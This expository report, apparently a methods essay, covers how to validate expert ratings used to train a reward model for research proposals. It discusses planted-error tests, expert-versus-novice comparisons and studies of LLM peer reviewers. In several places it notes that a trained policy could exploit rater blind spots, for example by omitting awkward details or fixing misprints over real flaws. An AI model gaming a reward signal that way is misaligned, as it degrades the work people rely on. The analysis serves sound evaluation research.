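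A reward model has to put proposals in order, so a version for rankings would suit it. In *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues (2026) asked 720 people to compare countries by population, films by earnings and paintings by price. Participants' choices of the top item were about as accurate as random guesses. When they ranked all four items and predicted the most common ranking, the surprisingly popular rule found the top item more often than any standard voting method, even though those methods had three times as many votes.

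The laboratory could easily ask each expert how many colleagues will call a proposal useful. This would help if a minority of the experts weren't misled by the proposal's polish and knew that the others were. It wouldn't help if all the experts were misled, and Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that misleading evidence can lead the rule to a wrong answer. A panel of six is also small for this purpose, since one changed vote moves the result by 17 percentage points.

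### Weighting experts and finding careless ones

These models are useful when the main failings are those of individual experts. If one of the six guesses, that expert will agree with each colleague about 50% of the time, while the others agree with one another 68% of the time. With 120 proposals, each figure would usually vary by chance by no more than about nine points, so the guesser should stand out. The laboratory can then check how long this expert spent on each proposal and read their comments before deciding whether to drop their scores.

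Weighting helps when experts differ in skill and their errors are independent. For yes-or-no answers like these, the best weight for an expert with accuracy p is log(p / (1 − p)), which is 2.20 at 90% accuracy, 1.39 at 80% and 0.85 at 70%. The two weaker experts have a combined weight of 2.24, so together they narrowly outvote the best one.

When most of the experts rely on the same cue, the same calculation can give the best expert the least weight. Suppose a fourth expert, who ignores polish and judges usefulness with 90% accuracy, joins the three who follow polish. This expert would agree with each of the others only 55% of the time. The model would still fit perfectly, but it would estimate the fourth expert's accuracy at 58% and everyone else's at 80%. The fourth expert's weight would be 0.32, less than a quarter of the weight given to each of the others.

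## Planting known errors and seeing whether scores fall

Experts who judge polish and experts who judge usefulness can produce identical patterns of ratings, so the laboratory needs an experiment to tell them apart. It can take a polished proposal and change one detail so that the study no longer answers its question, while keeping the prose equally smooth. Experts who judge usefulness should score the changed copy lower, while those who judge polish will score both copies about the same.

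A planted error supplies a small piece of ground truth. Nobody knows the true quality of the original proposal, but the damaged copy is worse, because the only difference is the planted defect. The laboratory therefore knows that the copy should score lower, though not by how much. This test can expose an error that all the experts share, which checking their agreement would miss. If all six experts overlook a missing control group, they may agree closely about the damaged copy, but its score won't fall.

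### Making the damaged copies

The laboratory first lists the ways a proposal can be bad. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which tests automated reviewers of research papers, uses four types of error: surface errors such as a flipped sign in an equation, false claims, broken reasoning, and flawed experimental design. The laboratory chooses four that suit proposals: a wrong statistical calculation, a method that doesn't fit the stated aim, an unworkable timetable, and the omission of something essential.

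Omissions are easy to forget when planting errors, because people think of an error as something added. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first attempt was too easy for the language models being tested, so Litvak made the test harder by deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. In one paper, Litvak removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main outcome.

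The next step is to grade the errors by severity. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) used three levels. Among numerical errors, a mismatch in the second decimal place between the abstract and the body was subtle, a pair of swapped digits was clear, and a set of percentages adding up to more than 100 was blatant. These grades partly describe how easy an error is to see. The laboratory cares more about how much harm an error does, since an error that is hard to spot can still ruin a study.

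Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, came closer to grading harm. They had a language model map each paper's claims and the evidence for them, and counted the steps between the altered statement and a main claim. Automated reviewers caught more of the errors close to a main claim, and Teo and colleagues took this as support for their grades. The laboratory can't validate its grades this way, because it wants to use them to test whether its experts respond to severity. Instead, two methodologists from outside the panel grade each error as minor, serious or fatal before any expert reads it.

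Each damaged copy gets only one error, so that any fall in its score has a single cause. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, put 14 errors into each of three medical papers. They suspect that some reviewers stopped looking once they had found enough to condemn the paper. Zubeldia and colleagues put four errors into each copy. The severity of the other three made no measurable difference to whether a reviewer caught a given error, but they had no copies with only one error, so they couldn't tell whether the presence of the others mattered.

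The laboratory then checks that each edit is a real defect and that a reader could find it. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, left in the paper the evidence against each altered statement. For example, a method might be 2.5 times as fast in the abstract but still 2.25 times as fast in the results.

People can disagree about whether an edit does any harm. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, altered papers so that their findings no longer followed from their results, for instance by presenting a correlation as a cause. Their annotators judged 90.2% of the edits to be real defects, but agreement on this question was only 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Harmless edits make the average drop in scores smaller. If a tenth of the laboratory's errors did no harm, an average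 drop of 1.2 points would mean a drop of about 1.3 for the harmful ones. The laboratory therefore prepares 50 damaged copies and keeps 40 that both methodologists, working separately, consider worse than the original.

Finally, the writing style should not reveal the edit. When people read 50 of the 1,164 passages that Teo and colleagues had altered, they found that 34% didn't flow from sentence to sentence and 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. An expert might mark such a passage down for clumsy writing without noticing the error. To prevent this, the laboratory also rewrites a sentence at the same place in the clean twin, without changing its meaning. It then shows outsiders short extracts that contain the edited sentence but not the evidence against it. If they can pick out the damaged version more than half the time, the style still reveals the edit.

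### Measuring the drop

In the first session, three experts score each copy without having seen its twin. The damaged copies score 1.2 points lower on average.

The variance components determine the uncertainty. Apart from the damage, twins share the item part of the score, so the noise in one expert's score has a variance of 0.4 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.4. Averaging three experts reduces this to 0.8, and the difference between two such averages has a variance of 1.6. Averaging over 40 pairs reduces that to 0.04, which gives a standard error of 0.2 and a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 1.6.

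In the second session the experts read the other copies, so the laboratory can compare each expert's scores for the two copies in a pair. This cancels out leniency and personal preference, and narrows the interval to about 1.0 to 1.4. But an expert who remembers the first copy may notice what changed. If the damaged copies lose many more points in the second session than in the first, the laboratory should rely on the first session's scores.

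Splitting the pairs by severity gives these results, if errors of the same grade all cost about the same:

| Severity | Pairs | Mean drop | Interval, first session | Interval, both sessions | Chance that one expert scores the damaged copy lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 13 | 0.4 | −0.3 to 1.1 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 62% |
| Serious | 14 | 1.2 | 0.5 to 1.9 | 0.9 to 1.5 | 83% |
| Fatal | 13 | 2.0 | 1.3 to 2.7 | 1.7 to 2.3 | 94% |

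The last column does not account for ties and is based on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve. It shows how often the experts would score the original above the damaged copy, which matters when a reward model is trained on such pairs. For minor errors, 38% of the pairs would train the model to score the damaged copy higher.

The increase in the score drop from minor to fatal errors is better evidence that the metric is valid than the average drop alone. Experts who dislike any sign of carelessness might deduct as much for a misprint as for a fatal flaw, and a policy trained on their scores would learn to fix misprints rather than serious flaws.

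An average can also hide a type of error that barely affects the score. If the four types lowered scores by 2.0, 1.6, 1.2 and 0 points, the mean drop would still be 1.2. With ten pairs of each type and both sessions, the interval for each type would be about ±0.3, narrow enough to show that one type has almost no effect. If that type were omissions, a policy could learn to leave out anything awkward.

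The laboratory also asks the experts to list each proposal's faults, which gives a detection rate. Suppose they name the planted error in 65% of their readings of damaged copies, and complain of the same fault in 5% of their readings of the clean twins. The 5% is the false-alarm rate. If an expert who sees a fault takes off 2.0 points for it, the expected drop is

(0.65 − 0.05) × 2.0 = 1.2

This is a simplification, because experts can lower a score without being able to say why. But it shows that the same drop could come from 30% of experts each taking off 4 points. In that case, the experts would need help finding errors. If they instead found nearly every error but took off very little, the scoring instructions would need to change.

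False alarms are harder to count across a whole document, because copies without planted errors still contain mistakes of their own. *To Err Is Human* (2025) ran an automated checker on 60 published AI papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it flagged. A complaint about an unaltered copy may therefore be correct, and Zubeldia and colleagues judged each one separately before calling it false.

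They report false alarms as a share of all a reviewer's complaints, which can be misleading. On machine-learning papers, a longer prompt cut the false alarms from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 12 to 9. But it also cut total complaints from 131 to 69, so the rate rose from 9% to 13%. The laboratory should also report the number of false alarms per document.

### Noticing an error and lowering the score

The largest study of human reviewers, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), began as a test of whether training helps. In it, 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* received three reports of clinical trials, each with nine major and five minor errors inserted. On average, they found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Reviewers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.9 errors according to *Keep calm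 and carry on*.

Between the first and second papers, one group attended a one-day workshop and another received a self-taught package. On the second paper, the trained groups found an average of 2.96 and 3.14 major errors, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. By the third paper, the difference was no longer significant after adjustment. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of the evidence up to April 2022, found only one trial that measured error detection, apparently this one. Its result, 3.25 errors with training and 2.7 without, was rated as low-confidence.

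The reviewers found fewer than a third of the errors, but their overall verdicts were better. Even in the untrained group, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper. A reviewer needs to find only one fatal flaw to reach the right verdict. Among reviewers who rejected a paper, over 60% had noticed its biased method of assigning patients to treatments, compared with under 40% of the others. However, every reviewer received the damaged versions, so we can't know how many would have rejected the originals too.

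Language models can fail in the opposite way, by finding an error but hardly lowering the score. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) had three sizes of Anthropic's Claude review 60 recent papers and score each from 0 to 100. Some copies had one or five numbers changed to contradict the rest of the paper. Another version had no experiments section and no tables.

| | Haiku (small) | Sonnet (medium) | Opus (large) |
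|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews quoting at least one of five wrong numbers | 93% | 92% | 98% |
| Drop for one wrong number | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Drop for five wrong numbers | 2.6 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Drop when all the evidence is missing | 0.1 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Typical difference between two reviews of the same clean paper | 4.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 |

On clean papers, 6% to 14% of reviews quoted one of the same values by coincidence, so most mentions were responses to the planted errors. The score drops from five wrong numbers are too consistent across papers to be chance. But for Haiku and Sonnet, the drops are smaller than the difference between two reviews of an unchanged paper, so a writer who compared one score from before an error with one from after would often see the score rise.

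It isn't obvious how much five wrong numbers should lower a paper's score, since a good paper with five slips may still be good. The version without evidence gives a firmer standard. Nguyen and Bagci decided in advance to count a reviewer's scores as informative only if removing the evidence lowered them by at least 10 points, and none of the three reviewers met this condition. By their own rule, their main comparison, between wrong and deleted numbers, was therefore inconclusive. The laboratory's fatal errors serve the same purpose. If even those barely changed the scores, the laboratory could not learn how the experts weigh small faults from a small drop for minor errors.

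The rating format also matters. When models in a pilot study saw the clean and damaged copies side by side, they preferred the clean one in 88% to 94% of pairs. The laboratory, however, plans to use scores that experts give to one proposal at a time. Success in side-by-side comparisons would be evidence for a different metric, so the laboratory has to run the test one proposal at a time too.

### What automated reviewers catch

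A laboratory that has a language model apply its experts' rubric can run the same test on the model much more cheaply. Zubeldia and colleagues gave twelve automated reviewers 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, with 357 planted errors in all. Each paper came as one clean copy and three damaged ones. Three of the models received either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of instructions on what to check:

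| Share of planted errors caught | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

With the same short prompt, the best and worst models differ by about 50 percentage points. Changing the prompt can make nearly as much difference. A laboratory therefore needs to repeat the test when it changes the model or the prompt.

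Every capable system detected errors more often as their severity increased, and most systems made few false complaints, except about mathematics. Among the leading systems, 30% of complaints about mathematics were false in the clean astrophysics papers and 67% in the clean machine-learning papers.

Errors that a reader can't check from the page alone were harder to catch. In astrophysics, Skepthical, the researchers' own reviewer, caught 47% of the false statements about cited papers, and no other system caught more than 27%. Skepthical always retrieves the cited paper, while a coding agent with access to the same papers never looked them up. The laboratory's experts will also be judging such statements without the cited papers if they have 15 minutes per proposal and no time to look up references.

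In Litvak's benchmark, the best system caught 71 of the 100 errors and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. For one of them, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Without that statement, readers can't tell whether the researchers reported only the measures that gave a good result. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, whereas combining different models found many. Similarly, a second expert at the laboratory adds more than a second reading by the first.

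These results need some caution because Litvak checked only some of the errors by hand and did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5, the best system, made 512 comments on the ten papers and the worst made 125, so part of GPT-5.5's lead may come from making more comments. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* used a similar method in eight fields, and Litvak reports that the best configuration in that paper found 71.6% of the errors.

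Earlier and smaller models did much worse. Dycke and Gurevych tested twelve automated reviewers, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Phi-4, and found that faulty reasoning had no significant effect on the reviews' tone, attention to soundness or scores. To check that their method could detect an effect, they also wrote artificial reviews that mentioned the error and lowered the score, and these did differ significantly. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, later trained a small model to log claims it had yet to verify. It identified 27% of the same kind of errors, compared with 21% for the best alternative they tried. Faults in reasoning may be harder to catch than wrong numbers, but these studies are hard to compare because they used different models.

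Somebody also has to decide whether a comment matches a planted error. For the *BMJ* reviews, two people counted the errors, and their counts had an intraclass correlation of 0.91. Researchers who test language models usually use another model for this. The model that Teo and colleagues used recognised only 86.8% of the correct detections in a test sample, which would turn a true detection rate of 70% into a measured 61%. The laboratory has few enough comments to match them by hand.

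### Planted errors may be easier than natural ones

Researchers choose planted errors that can be found, so these may be easier to detect than real mistakes. A planted error usually contradicts something else in the proposal, because that is how the researcher makes sure it is an error. A real mistake may run through the whole proposal without contradicting anything, such as a questionnaire that doesn't measure what its author thinks it does.

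Some evidence suggests that natural errors are harder to find than planted ones. NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* describes an editorial that mentions a study in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report. The *BMJ* reviewers missed about 70% of the major errors planted in theirs. But the two groups read different documents, and many of the discrepancies may have been trivial.

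*To Err Is Human* shows why natural errors can't simply replace planted ones. Of the mistakes its checker flagged in published papers, 83.2% were real, but nobody knows how many others it missed. To estimate that, the researchers had to insert 90 mistakes themselves, and the checker found 60% of them.

The objection casts more doubt on a passed test than on a failed one. Dycke and Gurevych argue that a reviewer who doesn't react to flawed logic under controlled conditions won't react to it in real papers, but that one who does react won't necessarily perform well elsewhere. This holds as long as the planted errors are no harder to find than real ones, which is another reason to check the planted errors.

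The laboratory can also make the planted errors more natural by reusing real ones. Researchers often keep early drafts in which a colleague later found a mistake. With the author's permission, the laboratory can put that mistake back into the finished proposal. These errors fooled at least one competent person, and the correction documents what was wrong. However, this method leaves out mistakes that no colleague noticed.

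### Experts may suspect a test

Experts who know that some documents contain deliberate errors will look harder than usual. Schroter and colleagues told the *BMJ* reviewers that the papers were part of a study. Some reviewers came across the original articles. A few of these reviewers assumed the papers must be good, while others realised that someone had added errors to them and looked harder.

Telling reviewers to look for errors can increase how many they find, at least when the reviewers are language models. In Alharbi's experiment, two models found 12.1% of 145 planted errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when the prompt also told them to cross-check numbers and figures. If the laboratory warned its experts during the test but not in normal scoring, they might score more carefully in the test than they ever will when producing training data.

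In the first session, the laboratory's experts read 90 documents, 20 of them damaged. The set includes rough drafts and rejected proposals, so the experts will expect faults and are less likely to suspect tampering than if the other documents were flawless. After the second session, the laboratory asks them whether they thought anyone had tampered with the documents. Suspicious experts should also complain more about clean copies, and the drop in scores should grow during the session as more experts become suspicious. If neither happens, suspicion probably had little effect.

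### Local errors don't test originality or importance

The laboratory defined its score as how useful the results would be to other researchers, but an expert could catch every wrong sample size and still be unable to tell an important question from a trivial one. Zubeldia and colleagues leave novelty and significance out of their benchmark because these are harder to quantify and generally have no clear ground truth. Even novices may catch some local errors, so they score the damaged copies too.

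Researchers can go further by weakening the whole argument in stages. Suppose a proposal would test whether a cheap blood test can detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before doctors recognise it. In a weaker version, the study recruits only patients whose doctors have already diagnosed sepsis, so the result would be less useful for treatment. In an even weaker version, the study addresses a question that a large published trial has already answered. All three versions have correct statistics, a sensible timetable and equally good prose. If the experts judge usefulness, the score should fall at each step.

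Editing alone doesn't guarantee that these versions are worse. A wrong calculation is wrong whatever anyone thinks of it, but a repeat of a published trial could be valuable if people doubt the first result. The laboratory can have outside judges compare the versions side by side and keep only the series that they all rank in the same order. But if those judges share the panel's mistaken ideas about importance, they will approve a series that rewards the same mistakes. The closer an edit comes to the quality that the score is supposed to measure, the more the test depends on expert judgement.

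Harmless edits can expose some of these shared mistakes. If experts overrate a fashionable method, the original and the copy with the planted error benefit equally, so the score may still drop as expected. To test for this bias, the laboratory can make second copies of 20 proposals that use ordinary regression, and describe the same calculation as machine learning in those copies. The study is unchanged, so the scores should not differ. If the relabelled copies score a point higher, the laboratory has measured a shared error that no agreement coefficient could show. With all six experts reading both copies, it could estimate the difference to within about ±0.23 points, and the extra readings would cost about $6,000. It can test the effect of length or a famous institution's name in the same way, but it must first suspect that these features affect scores.

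Planting errors also tests only whether scores fall when a proposal gets worse. Researchers can't turn an ordinary proposal into a brilliant one on demand to check that its score rises. A panel might therefore reliably punish faults and still give its highest scores to safe, competent work.

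## Comparing experts with novices

The laboratory's experts mark damaged proposals down by 1.2 points, but a careful reader with no special knowledge might do the same. To test this, the laboratory gives the same documents to six novices. If the experts' result depends on expertise, the novices should mark the damaged proposals down by less. If they mark them down just as much, the experts may be relying on something anyone can see, such as contradictory numbers or the length of a proposal.

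This known-groups test comes from education, where exam designers check that trained people score higher than untrained people. For example, *Cross-cultural adaptation and validation of the Chinese version* describes a test of how well physiotherapists use research evidence. The 13 experts averaged 115.3 points and the 33 novices 79.7, although the experts did significantly better on only 6 of the 13 questions. Unlike an exam, the laboratory's proposals have no answer key, so the laboratory first has to decide what would count as a better score.

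### Choosing the novices

The choice of novices determines which kind of expertise the test can detect:

- Lay people lack both scientific training and knowledge of the field. They will probably score proposals differently from experts, but the difference won't show which of the two mattered.
- Doctoral students in the same field know its methods but haven't led a project, so they can show whether that experience matters. They may have picked up the field's fashions, though, and share the experts' errors.
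- Experienced researchers from another field can read a study plan critically but don't know what this field needs. They are also less likely to share its fashions.

The laboratory chooses as novices six researchers who have led projects in unrelated fields. Because they are so capable, a gap between them and the experts is harder to find, but it is better evidence of a difference in knowledge of the field.

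The expert and novice panels should be the same size, because averaging more scores reduces noise. If two novices' scores correlate at 0.30 and two experts' scores at 0.44, the average score from twelve novices is about as reliable as the average from six experts.

Both groups should also put in equal effort. The physiotherapy experts spent an average of 39 minutes on their test and the novices 30, which may explain part of the gap in their results. The laboratory gives both groups the same instructions, schedule, time and fee, and doesn't tell either group about the comparison. Whoever matches the comments to the planted errors doesn't know which group wrote each comment.

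Paying novices the experts' rate uses the full $36,000 in the budget, plus $12,000 for the damaged copies. If that is too much, the novices can read only the 40 pairs, for $24,000.

### What to compare

Some comparisons are much more informative than others. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, with results the laboratory might get:

| Comparison | Experts | Novices | What else could explain a gap |
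|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score of undamaged proposals | 5.5 | 6.2 | Strictness |
| Correlation between two raters in the group | 0.44 | 0.30 | Fashions learned in training |
| Drop for damaged copies | 1.2 | 0.3 | Skill at spotting errors but not at judging usefulness |
| Correlation with the results of finished projects | Not yet known | Not yet known | Chance, with only 30 projects |

The difference in mean scores shows almost nothing, because two panels of six experts could easily differ by 0.7 points if one happened to be stricter.

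Closer agreement among the experts suggests that they see something the novices miss, but they could also share an error. The laboratory can also check how similarly the two panels rank the proposals. Suppose their average scores correlate at 0.40. The reliability is 0.83 for the experts' average and 0.72 for the novices', so the correlation without noise would be 0.40 / √(0.83 × 0.72) = 0.52. The experts' scores therefore reflect a good deal that the novices' scores don't. If the correlation without noise were 0.97, the experts would add almost nothing.

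Planted errors give the comparison a known right answer and cancel out differences in strictness. The experts' scores drop by 0.9 points more than the novices', with an interval of about 0.7 to 1.1 for these twelve people. The interval for experts and novices in general is wider, about 0.4 to 1.4 if the amount individuals deduct varies within each group with a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

The laboratory then compares deductions by severity, and finds that the experts' rise from 0.4 points for minor errors to 2.0 for fatal ones. If the novices deduct about 0.3 points whatever the severity, the groups differ by only 0.1 points on minor errors but by 1.7 on fatal ones. We would expect this pattern if the novices notice carelessness but don't understand its consequences.

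The comments can show why the novices deduct so little. Suppose they name the planted error in 20% of damaged copies, make the same complaint about 5% of clean ones, and deduct 2.0 points each time. Their expected drop in score is (0.20 − 0.05) × 2.0 = 0.3 points. These novices weigh errors as heavily as the experts do but usually overlook them. Novices who noticed errors as often as the experts but deducted only half a point would produce the same drop. Those novices might be able to replace the experts if they had a guide to how serious each error is.

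Accuracy on outcomes is the strongest evidence, because the laboratory's score is a prediction. But if the experts' scores correlated 0.72 with project results and the novices' scores correlated 0.35, a study of 30 projects would have only about a two-in-three chance of detecting the difference.

Whether experts outperform novices also depends on how accuracy is measured. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, had academic experts and nonexperts forecast how 15 different incentives and psychological treatments would affect people's effort on a task. The experts made more accurate forecasts but were no better at ranking the treatments, which is what matters most for a reward model. Experts with more citations or higher academic rank were no more accurate than other experts.

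### Journal editors and junior researchers

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, compared senior and junior judges of research ideas. They sorted 19 management journals into four tiers and chose 30 recent articles from each tier. A language model reduced each article to a pitch of 120 to 150 words that left out the results, authors and journal. Raters picked the tier from the pitch, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

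The senior panel consisted of journal editors and editorial board members. The junior panel consisted of doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and early-career faculty.

| | Senior panel | Junior panel |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 48 | 174 |
| Total ratings | 384 | 2,530 |
| Ratings per pitch | 3.2 | 21.1 |
| Mean accuracy of individuals | 36.2% | 31.7% |
| Accuracy of majority vote, excluding ties | 41.6% (89 pitches) | 40.8% (103 pitches) |
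| Majority vote with panels of equal size | 41.6% | 36.1% |
| Agreement on tiers (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.047 | 0.032 |

The junior majority did almost as well as the senior one, but it had over six times as many votes per pitch. When Gong and colleagues sampled junior panels of the same size as the senior ones, the juniors' accuracy fell to 36.1%. The researchers could not distinguish this from the seniors' 41.6%, which has a margin of error of about 10 points.

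That doesn't show that the groups are equally good. Individual seniors were right 4.5 percentage points more often than juniors, and a rough calculation that treats every rating as independent gives an interval of about −1 to 10 points. The seniors may have no advantage, or one large enough to be useful.

No marker of expertise predicted accuracy within the senior panel. Career stage made no detectable difference, and the correlation between a rating being right and the rater's confidence was only 0.06. For familiarity with the topic, it was 0.01. The laboratory therefore shouldn't give extra weight to its most senior or most confident expert without other evidence. But everyone on this panel was an editor or board member, so these correlations can't show how they differ from outsiders.

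The two panels also overlapped in experience, since the senior panel included five assistant professors and the junior panel included early-career faculty. Nobody from outside management took part, so the study compared more and less senior insiders. True novices might have done worse than either group.

Conditions also differed between the two groups. Gong and colleagues excluded juniors who averaged less than a minute per pitch, whose accuracy was 25.3%, but kept all the seniors in the main analysis. The median completion times work out at roughly two minutes per pitch for seniors and three for juniors. Haste may have lowered the seniors' accuracy, although filtering their panel as well gave a majority accuracy of 39.7%, slightly lower than without the filter.

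Counting only exact matches also hides some skill at ranking. Someone who placed every pitch one tier too low, except those already in the lowest tier, would rank the pitches almost perfectly but be right only 25% of the time, the same as a guesser. The seniors shared a rough sense of order, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.31 when the order of the tiers is taken into account.

The biggest limitation is that journal tier is only a proxy for quality, as Gong and colleagues acknowledge. Where an article appears also depends on its results and writing, which the raters could not see. An editor who gives a high rating to an excellent idea from a low-tier journal is scored as wrong. The pitches contain clues to the tier, since models the researchers trained on publication records reached 59.2%, but these clues could reflect what journals accept rather than what is useful. The low human scores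 therefore don't measure how well the laboratory's own experts can predict useful results.

### Tasks where experts do much better

Expertise makes a large difference in recognising AI-written text, a task where the right answers are known. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, showed people 60 articles, half of them written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Four people who didn't use language models for writing identified 56.7% of the AI articles, but they also called about 52% of the human articles AI-written, so they were close to guessing. Five people who often wrote with these models identified 92.7% of the AI articles and misjudged only 3.3% of the human ones.

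The explanations people gave help show where the gap came from. Non-users took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, while frequent users knew which words and phrases the models overuse. Confidence would have been a poor guide, because the two groups rated theirs similarly, at 4.0 out of 5 for non-users and 4.4 for frequent users.

Nine people is a small sample, and Russell and colleagues got the idea from one frequent user who did almost perfectly in a first group of five. They then recruited four more people with a similar background, and all four did well. Those four are better evidence than the first user because the researchers chose them before seeing their answers.

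The skill didn't always carry over to newer models. One of the five experts identified 86.7% of the GPT-4o articles but only 16.7% of those written by the later o1-pro. The laboratory should therefore repeat its own comparison when the proposals change, especially once a model has been trained with a reward to write them.

Expert and lay readers also differ when they judge literary writing, where there is no answer key. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 general readers with a college education. The readers compared pairs of short passages, one by a trained writer and one by AI, both imitating the same author. The trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, while the general readers preferred the AI's. Agreement on quality, measured by kappa,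 was 0.41 among trained readers and 0.08 among general readers.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the majority votes in a similar comparison, before and after developers fine-tuned the AI on the author's own books:

| Share of comparisons won by human writing | Experts | Lay readers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with instructions and examples only | 82.7% | 44.0% | 38.7 points |
| AI fine-tuned on the author's books | 37.8% | 31.1% | 6.7 points |

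The first row shows that the experts respond to something most lay readers don't, but this could be a matter of taste. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) identifies a group of mostly lay readers who prioritise readability and varied vocabulary. If literary quality is what competent critics judge it to be, the agreement among trained readers supports their judgments. However, the trained readers in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues had also written the human passages, though they never judged their own, so they may have been rewarding a style that writing programmes teach.

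### Why a gap doesn't prove validity

Experts differ from novices in many ways, and any of these differences could explain a gap in their scores. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, imagine a test meant to measure surgical stitching that measures only whether people keep their instruments sterile. Experienced doctors would still score higher than medical students, because they are better at both skills.

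Researchers often rely on this weak evidence anyway. Of 417 studies of simulation-based tests for health professionals, 306 compared experts with novices, and 138 of those reported no other evidence of validity.

Training can produce a gap between experts and novices even when the subject has no demonstrated validity. In *Can astrologers truly gain insights about people from entire astrological charts?*, Greenberg and Ferretti (2024) gave 152 astrologers detailed descriptions of 12 people. For each person, the astrologers picked the real birth chart from five options. Random guessing would give an average of 2.4 correct answers and 20% agreement between astrologers.

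| Experience, as described by the astrologers | Answers they thought they got right | Answers they got right | Agreement between two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 5.0 | 2.3 | 22.2% |
| Experienced amateur | 6.3 | 2.7 | 23.3% |
| Between amateur and expert | 6.7 | 2.4 | 21.2% |
| Expert | 9.3 | 2.6 | 20.8% |
| World-class expert | 10.2 | 2.2 | 28.3% |

Confidence rose steadily with experience, but accuracy stayed at about the level of guessing. The self-described world-class experts agreed with one another most, compared with 20.5% agreement among people who had never practised astrology. This could be chance, because there were only five such experts. Shared training could also explain it, since people who learn the same rules for reading a chart tend to choose the same answer, whether or not the rules work.

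After seeing the results, Greenberg and Ferretti also looked separately at 17 astrologers they could confirm were professionals. This group averaged 3.29 correct answers, significantly more than guessing would give, but the six with the strongest credentials averaged only 2.83. Researchers who try enough definitions of an expert will eventually find one that produces a gap, which is another reason for the laboratory to fix its definition in advance.

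A gap between experts and novices can also reveal an error that the experts learned in training. The laboratory can test for this with the 20 pairs in which one copy calls ordinary regression "machine learning". If the label raises the experts' scores by 1.0 point and the scores of novices, who are researchers from other fields, by 0.2, the experts are more biased. Having six novices read these 20 pairs would cost at most $12,000.

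### Why novices may do as well

Cook and Hatala argue that failing to find an expected difference between experts and novices is powerful evidence against a score. This is true only if the task requires expertise, the groups differ in that expertise, and the study is large enough to detect the difference.

Experts and novices sometimes score alike because the task is easy. *Comparing study features is easy but identifying next steps is hard* describes a test of critical thinking in ecology on which 39 experts averaged 78% and 582 introductory students averaged 65%. Experts and students did not differ significantly when comparing the work of two research groups, but experts did better when deciding what the researchers should do next. A test with only the comparison questions would not have shown a significant difference between experts and students.

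Expertise may also matter only for rare defects. Suppose 6 of the laboratory's 120 proposals have a fatal flaw, for which experts deduct 1.7 points more than novices do. Across all 120, this changes the difference in mean scores by less than 0.1 points, which would be too small to distinguish from noise. Yet catching these flaws could be the reason for hiring experts. A model trained on the novices' scores might learn to produce such flaws often, because novices would deduct almost nothing for them. The laboratory avoids this problem by including enough proposals with planted errors to compare the groups separately on fatal flaws.

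If the novices matched the experts even on fatal errors, with a narrow interval around the difference, the laboratory would have good reason to think this part of the score doesn't need experts. The score could still be valid, because both groups might be right. If both panels also predicted the results of finished projects equally well, the laboratory could keep the metric and hire cheaper raters.

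## Checking ratings against outcomes that arrive later

When experts and novices score proposals differently, the scores alone don't show which group is right. To find out, the laboratory pays teams to carry out 30 of its 120 proposals and checks whether those with higher scores turn out better. These delayed outcomes can expose an error that all the experts share, because they depend on experimental results rather than expert judgment.

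### Choosing the outcome and freezing the ratings

Several records could stand in for a project's usefulness to other researchers:

| Outcome | When it is available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the proposed method beat existing ones | When the project ends | A negative result can also be useful |
| Blind reviews of the finished project | A few weeks later | New reviewers may share the first panel's errors |
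| Other people's use of the data or code | After a year or more | Depends on publicity |
| Citations | After two years or more | Depends on publicity and fashion |

The laboratory chooses blind reviews as its main outcome, with four new reviewers per project who have seen neither the proposal nor its scores. It names this outcome in advance because, even if the scores were worthless and the four outcomes were unrelated to each other, there would be a 19% chance that at least one outcome correlated significantly with the scores.

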